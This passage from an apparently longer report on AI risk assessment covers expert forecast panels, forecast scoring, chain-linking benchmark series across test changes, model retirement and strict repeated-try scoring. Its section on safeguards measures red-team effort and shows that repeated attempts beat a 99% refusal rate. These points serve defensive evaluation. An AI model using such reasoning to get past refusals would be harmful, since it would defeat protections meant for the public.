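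Comparing LEAP with the AI Impacts surveys is harder because their similar median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2050 in LEAP's eighth wave and 2047 in Grace and colleagues, come from different questions. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at almost all *non-physical* work, at no more than five times the cost, and asked when most LEAP members would agree that it existed. The 2050 date also assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. An overall probability of 50% therefore requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the overall halfway point at roughly 2057.

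### What judgement can include

The best argument for expert judgement is that risk depends on more than capability. IPCC authors consider how many people are exposed to a hazard and how well they can adapt. In a 2019 report on the oceans, they rated the risk from the same rise in sea level twice, once with little extra adaptation and once with the most that seemed possible. They could not have made that comparison from physical measurements alone.

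LEAP's ninth wave comes closest to doing this for AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first assuming slow AI progress to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
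| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Like the embers, these figures separate how capable AI becomes from how dangerous it would be at that level. If FRI asked again in 2027 and the rapid-progress figures had fallen, the experts would presumably have become more confident in safeguards or institutions. A single overall probability couldn't show this, because it would also change whenever experts revised their views on the speed of progress.

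The comparison works only if "rapid progress" keeps its meaning, and FRI has already had trouble with these scenarios. It first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had actually estimated the percentage of LEAP members who would choose that scenario as the best description of 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress impossible could still have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose it. FRI corrected the wording of its report after readers objected. If it had changed the question instead, the old and new answers would not have been comparable.

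Changing membership is a bigger problem for the newest series from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), in which the forecasters are AI models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that reports the median forecast of the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. In September, their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with the human experts' 2% on a similar question. The four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

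The members change by design whenever a better model appears. Suppose the middle two forecasts were 5.5% and 6.5%, and a new model that forecasts 7% replaces the one at 1.5%. The median rises from 6% to 6.75%, although nothing has happened in the world and no model has changed its forecast. FRI publishes each model's figure separately, so readers can check whether a change in members moved the median, at least while the old models can still be run.

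Herding is difficult to rule out in any of these series. LEAP members don't have to reach a consensus, which removes some of the pressure to agree that exists in an IPCC meeting, but they read the same news and can look up the panel's earlier results. AI models trained on much of the same text may also share errors. Agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right, and on some questions LEAP's experts don't agree. When they estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

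### Scoring the forecasts

Some of these judgements can now be checked against events. In the fourth AI Impacts survey, of December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). If the solution holds up, the median was about 28 years too late.

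Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to LEAP, scored his own and other people's forecasts and found that they repeatedly underestimated AI progress. He had expected a top score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average. Models reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but an earlier tournament supports his finding. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered predictions from 169 people in 2022 and scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's report, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Across all subjects, however, superforecasters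 and specialists did about equally well.

Scoring can reveal a bias shared by the whole group, as with the Cold War missile forecasts, and show which kinds of forecast it affects. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve but, according to Todd, were right that there would be no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. An assessor could reasonably treat the same panel's capability forecasts as probably too low without adjusting its economic forecasts in the same way.

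The misses aren't independent, though, because faster AI progress makes forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue too low at the same time. Forecasters may also have corrected the bias since. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he changed his assumptions at the end of 2025.

Forecasting questions need clear rules for how they resolve, and these can depend on the same tests that experts were supposed to improve on. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon on METR's benchmark would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model. METR has since changed its tasks again, so FRI has to specify which version counts. Strict rules can also exclude events that seem relevant. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models,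 but this didn't count towards a LEAP question about governments restricting a release, because the models had already been released.

Conditional forecasts take longer to score. LEAP's experts predicted that Americans would report cybercrime losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the total in 2027, but nobody will know until 2030 which forecast to compare it with.

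Scoring forecasts hardly helps with the gravest risks. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. If one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, another puts it at 3%, and no catastrophe happens, they score 0.000009 and 0.0009. Both look almost perfect, although one thought the danger was ten times as great. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify its most accurate panel members from questions that resolve sooner, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Those members' forecasts of next year's benchmark results will deserve more weight, but skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to events that have never happened.

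## How would a yearly AI risk assessment be built to stay comparable?

A small team starting a yearly AI risk assessment could borrow most of its method from official statistics. Statistical offices have published figures on prices, jobs and output for decades while repeatedly changing how they collect them. They often keep a survey the same for as long as possible, as *Quality procedures for survey transitions* notes, and then change it in planned steps. AI assessors can't wait as long because their tests saturate quickly, so they should settle on a routine for replacing tests before the first edition.

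### A fixed core and a rotating set

The team would split its indicators into a core set and a rotating set. The core set stays the same for several editions and supplies the headline trend. New tests enter through the rotating set, which can change every year, so they don't affect the trend.

| Part | Invented example | Rule for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Core: capability | 400 hacking tasks | Run the old and new tests together for one edition |
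| Core: safeguards | How often skilled testers get past a model's refusals in 40 hours | Keep the hours fixed and let the methods vary |
| Core: exposure | Number of companies that let AI agents act without approval | Report both definitions for a year |
| Core: judgement | Five forecasts from the same experts | Add new questions without rewording old ones |
| Rotating | A first test for a newly recognised risk | Drop it freely, or move it to the core after two good years |

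A small team can probably repeat no more than about six core indicators properly. For each test, the team records the tasks, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts, marking rule and baseline. The Scottish Government's *Guide to basic quality assurance in statistics* lists common reasons for sudden jumps in a series, and most have an equivalent in AI testing. For example, changing the survey contractor is like changing the marker in an AI test. People may also start to interpret an unchanged question differently, as a newer model may with an unchanged prompt.

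The team has to start work on a replacement long before a core test saturates. If the best score rises by about 18 points a year, and the team wants to link the old and new tests while that score is still below 80%, it should start once a model passes 60%.

### The overlap edition

In the year of the change, the team runs last year's model and this year's on both sets of tests. Suppose it gets these scores:

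| | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 58% | 70% |

A team that simply switched tests would have reported 40% last year and 70% this year, a rise of 30 points. But the new model beats the old one by only 18 points on the same tests. The other 12 points come from the new tests being easier. METR's overlap runs of three models worked similarly.

The split is simple here because the new tests raise both models' scores by the same amount. If the new model had scored 78% on them, its lead would be 18 points on the old tests and 26 on the new. The team should then report both figures, since neither is the "true" gain.

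Each score also has a sampling error, because the tasks are only a sample of those the team could have chosen. For a score of 40% on 100 independent tasks, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or about 5 points

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the 18-point gain would be about 7 points, and its 95% interval would run from 4 to 32. Comparing the models task by task usually narrows the interval. For example, if the new model solves 22 tasks that the old one failed and fails 4 that the old one solved, the interval runs from about 9 to 27.

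The 12-point difference between the tests is harder to estimate precisely because the two tests contain different tasks. With 100 tasks in each, the interval is about −2 to 26, so the new test might not be easier. With 400 tasks in each, the interval would narrow to about 5 to 19. Running more models on the same tasks would help much less.

### Joining the two series

After the overlap edition, the team can drop the old tests and still continue the old series. Economists call this chain-linking. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes it as joining two indices that overlap in one period by rescaling one so that they agree in that period.

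In the example, the new model took both sets of tests, scoring 58% on the old and 70% on the new. Suppose next year's best model takes only the new tests and scores 80%. There are at least three reasonable ways to convert that score to the old scale.

| Conversion | Next year's score on the old scale | Rise from 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 58/70 | 66% | 8 points |
| Subtract 12 points | 68% | 10 points |
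| Shift along the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses | 70% | 12 points |

Rescaling by multiplication suits economic output, which has no upper limit, but it turns a perfect score on the new tests into 83% on the old scale. The logistic curve avoids this problem and is probably the best choice for percentages. The team should choose a method before seeing next year's scores, because the choice alone can change the reported rise by half.

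When ONS updates the weights of a chain-linked index every year, the parts no longer necessarily add up to the total. An AI team that combined hacking, biology and safeguards into one number with yearly weights would have trouble explaining the total for the same reason, so a small team may do better to publish only the parts.

The other drawback is drift. ONS links its quarterly figures at the last quarter of each year, then adjusts them to agree with separately linked annual figures. A yearly AI series has nothing comparable to adjust to. If each link has an independent error of 3.5 points, five links have a combined error of about 8. Every few years, the team can check for drift by running a model from the first edition on the latest tests, if it can still run that model.

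### A published revision policy

The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005), a draft for comment, recommends that every statistical agency publish an online manual covering revisions and breaks in series, among other topics. For a small AI team, two pages would be enough. They should state how the team marks a break, when it recalculates old figures and whom it notifies first about a change.

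The simplest way to mark the break on a chart is to leave a gap in the line and print the overlap results beside it. Joining the points across the gap could lead readers to see the 30-point rise from the example as progress.

The Welsh Government's statement on revisions, *Statistics and research*, has several rules worth copying. Under one of them, officials announce significant changes of method, and their likely effect, before they publish the revised figures, so that users can understand the method first. An AI team could release its overlap table a month before the main report, so that journalists would already know about the 12 points when the 70% appeared.

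Where appropriate, the Welsh Government publishes the full time series with each release, because users who piece one together from separate releases can make mistakes. Combining the Arena ratings from two editions of the Stanford AI Index would be one such mistake.

The team should keep the original figures beside the rescored ones, partly to check its revisions for bias, as the Welsh Government does. If each year's first count of incidents rises as late entries arrive, the team can publish the newest count with a warning that it will probably rise too.

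When the team retires a core test, its past results should stay on the website. In its guidance *Changing or ceasing to publish official statistics*, the Government Statistical Service asks UK government statisticians to consider keeping past figures available even when no new ones will follow, and to help users understand how a replacement differs.

### Keeping old models within reach

If the developer withdraws the old model before the new tests are ready, the 52% in the overlap table will be missing. The team can still measure the 18-point gain on the old tests, since the new model can take them, but it can't check whether the gain is the same on the new tests.

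Losing access to the old model is much worse if the old tests are close to saturation, because the team would then need the old model's score on the new tests to measure how far ahead the new model is. A new scaffold causes a similar problem, because nobody can find out what the old model would have scored with it. If the old tests have also become unusable, the team has only the 40% and 70% scores and can't tell how much of the 30-point difference comes from the new model.

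In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents permanent loss, but it doesn't let outside evaluators run the stored models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to that model fail. The company hopes to make past models public again eventually, but the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

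The exception is Claude Opus 3. Researchers can apply to use it through the API, and Anthropic intends to grant access liberally, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic hasn't promised the same for other models.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models, but it gave only three for the last two text versions of GPT-4o. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which an evaluator could use if it had the money. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese article about the campaign to save GPT-4o, reports that campaigners asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the model. OpenAI hadn't replied by October.

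These retirements already affect the links between existing assessments. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2026, and OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December and GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. After that, none of the three models in METR's overlap runs will be available through its developer's standard API. The first version of GPT-4o, which Zhang, Zhang and Xu used as the zero point of their capability scale, was due to be retired in October.

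A provider can also send requests for an older model to a newer one. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing the test in *Humanity's First Exam*, but left it out of the results because Google had since retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An evaluator who didn't notice would record the newer model's score under the older name.

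A year of availability isn't quite enough for a yearly report to retest the same model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after its release, so a team that tested it three months after release would have lost access three months before the next edition. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model may stay available longer there.

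The team can protect itself in several ways:

- Include at least two open-weight models among those it reruns, and archive the software needed to run them.
- Draft next year's tests early and run them on this year's models straight away. Sixty days is too short to write a good test from nothing.
- Save complete transcripts, so that a new marker can rescore old answers without the model.
- Ask developers for a written agreement to rerun a few retired models once a year.

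An agreement would be most valuable for closed frontier models, which open-weight models can't fully replace. It may also be hardest to get for the most dangerous models, because a thief could steal any working copy.

### Once, or every time?

Most benchmarks report how often a model succeeds on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often it succeeds on every one of several tries, using 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

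If a model gets five of its six answers to a question right, its single-try score is 83%. If someone picks four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is 33%, while the chance that at least one is right is 100%. The strictest measure in the study requires four right answers to each of the four variants, or 16 in total.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Scoring by the strict measure therefore keeps a test useful for longer. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, which could easily be chance, while the strict score rose from 83.4% to 92.4%.

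A team can't calculate the strict score from the single-try score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, a 97.8% success rate would give it only a 70% chance of 16 right answers in a row. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. The team therefore has to run each task several times from the first edition, or it will have no earlier strict scores to compare against when single-try scores reach their maximum.

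The right measure depends on who can try again. Someone using a model to look for a security flaw may need only one success in a hundred attempts, while a hospital needs the right answer every time. Safeguards also have to work every time. If a model refuses a harmful request on 99% of independent attempts, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting past the refusal at least once.

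The assessment should report refusals in a separate column. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. If a developer made its safety filter less sensitive, a score calculated this way would rise even though the model was no more reliable.

Close variants also provide less information than separate tasks. With the correlations in this study, 100 tasks in families of four would provide as much information as roughly 63 to 79 independent tasks, so the 5-point error in the overlap example would be closer to 6 points.

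### Measuring exposure and safeguards

Capability tests will probably take up most of the budget because they are the easiest to repeat. A team that ran only these tests would miss the added risk in a year when models barely improved but companies gave them far more access to bank accounts and industrial controls. Even a rough count of these permissions, taken from the same companies each year, would help.

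Safeguards are hard to compare from year to year because developers block known tricks. Models would soon score almost perfectly on a fixed list of harmful prompts, even if a determined attacker could still get past their safeguards. It works better to hold the effort constant, for example by giving skilled testers 40 hours with each model. The testers will improve too, so they should also attack the same old open-weight model every year to measure how much they have improved.

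### Tasks held back for later years

Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private, so that developers can't train on most of the test. A yearly assessment could go further by withholding some tasks from every model until a later edition.

Suppose the team writes 300 tasks in the first year, randomly divides them into three sets, and uses one set a year. The sets will be equally hard on average, so the team doesn't need an overlap edition to switch sets. The team can also check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on different sets. If a model in year three scores 80% on the first set and 65% on the unused one, the first set has probably leaked, because chance wouldn't usually produce a gap that large. Unused tasks can still go out of date, especially if they involve current software.

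### Objections to the design

Developers can train for a fixed test when its tasks are public and, to a lesser extent, when they are private, by practising on similar tasks. Comparing results on the old and new tests in the overlap edition gives some warning of this. In the example, the new model gained 18 points on both sets. If it had gained 18 on the old tests and only 5 on the new, that would suggest the developer had trained for the old ones, although with 100 tasks in each set, a gap of that size could still be chance. The same gap across several of a company's models would be stronger evidence.

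A yearly report is also too slow to warn people about a dangerous model in time. Anthropic alone added more than a dozen models to its list in 2026, and a dangerous one could be in use for months before the next edition. The team should run the core tests on each major model at release, publish the results as provisional, then finalize them in the yearly edition and explain any changes. The IMF describes how economic statisticians already publish early estimates and revise them when better data arrive, and it warns that delaying revisions may make later ones larger.

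A risk newly added to the assessment has no figures from earlier years. The team can reconstruct a few years of capability figures by running archived models on the new test, but it can't do the same for exposure or intent. It should label the capability figures as reconstructions, because the people who wrote the test already knew which abilities to look for.

The team may have good security reasons to withhold dangerous tasks, and sometimes the scores of named models, but it can usually still disclose that the method changed, how many tasks it replaced and how far the overlap results moved. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of its secret files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. An auditor with clearance could later use the hash to confirm that the 2030 edition used the same tasks as the 2027 one, but not to judge whether those tasks were good.
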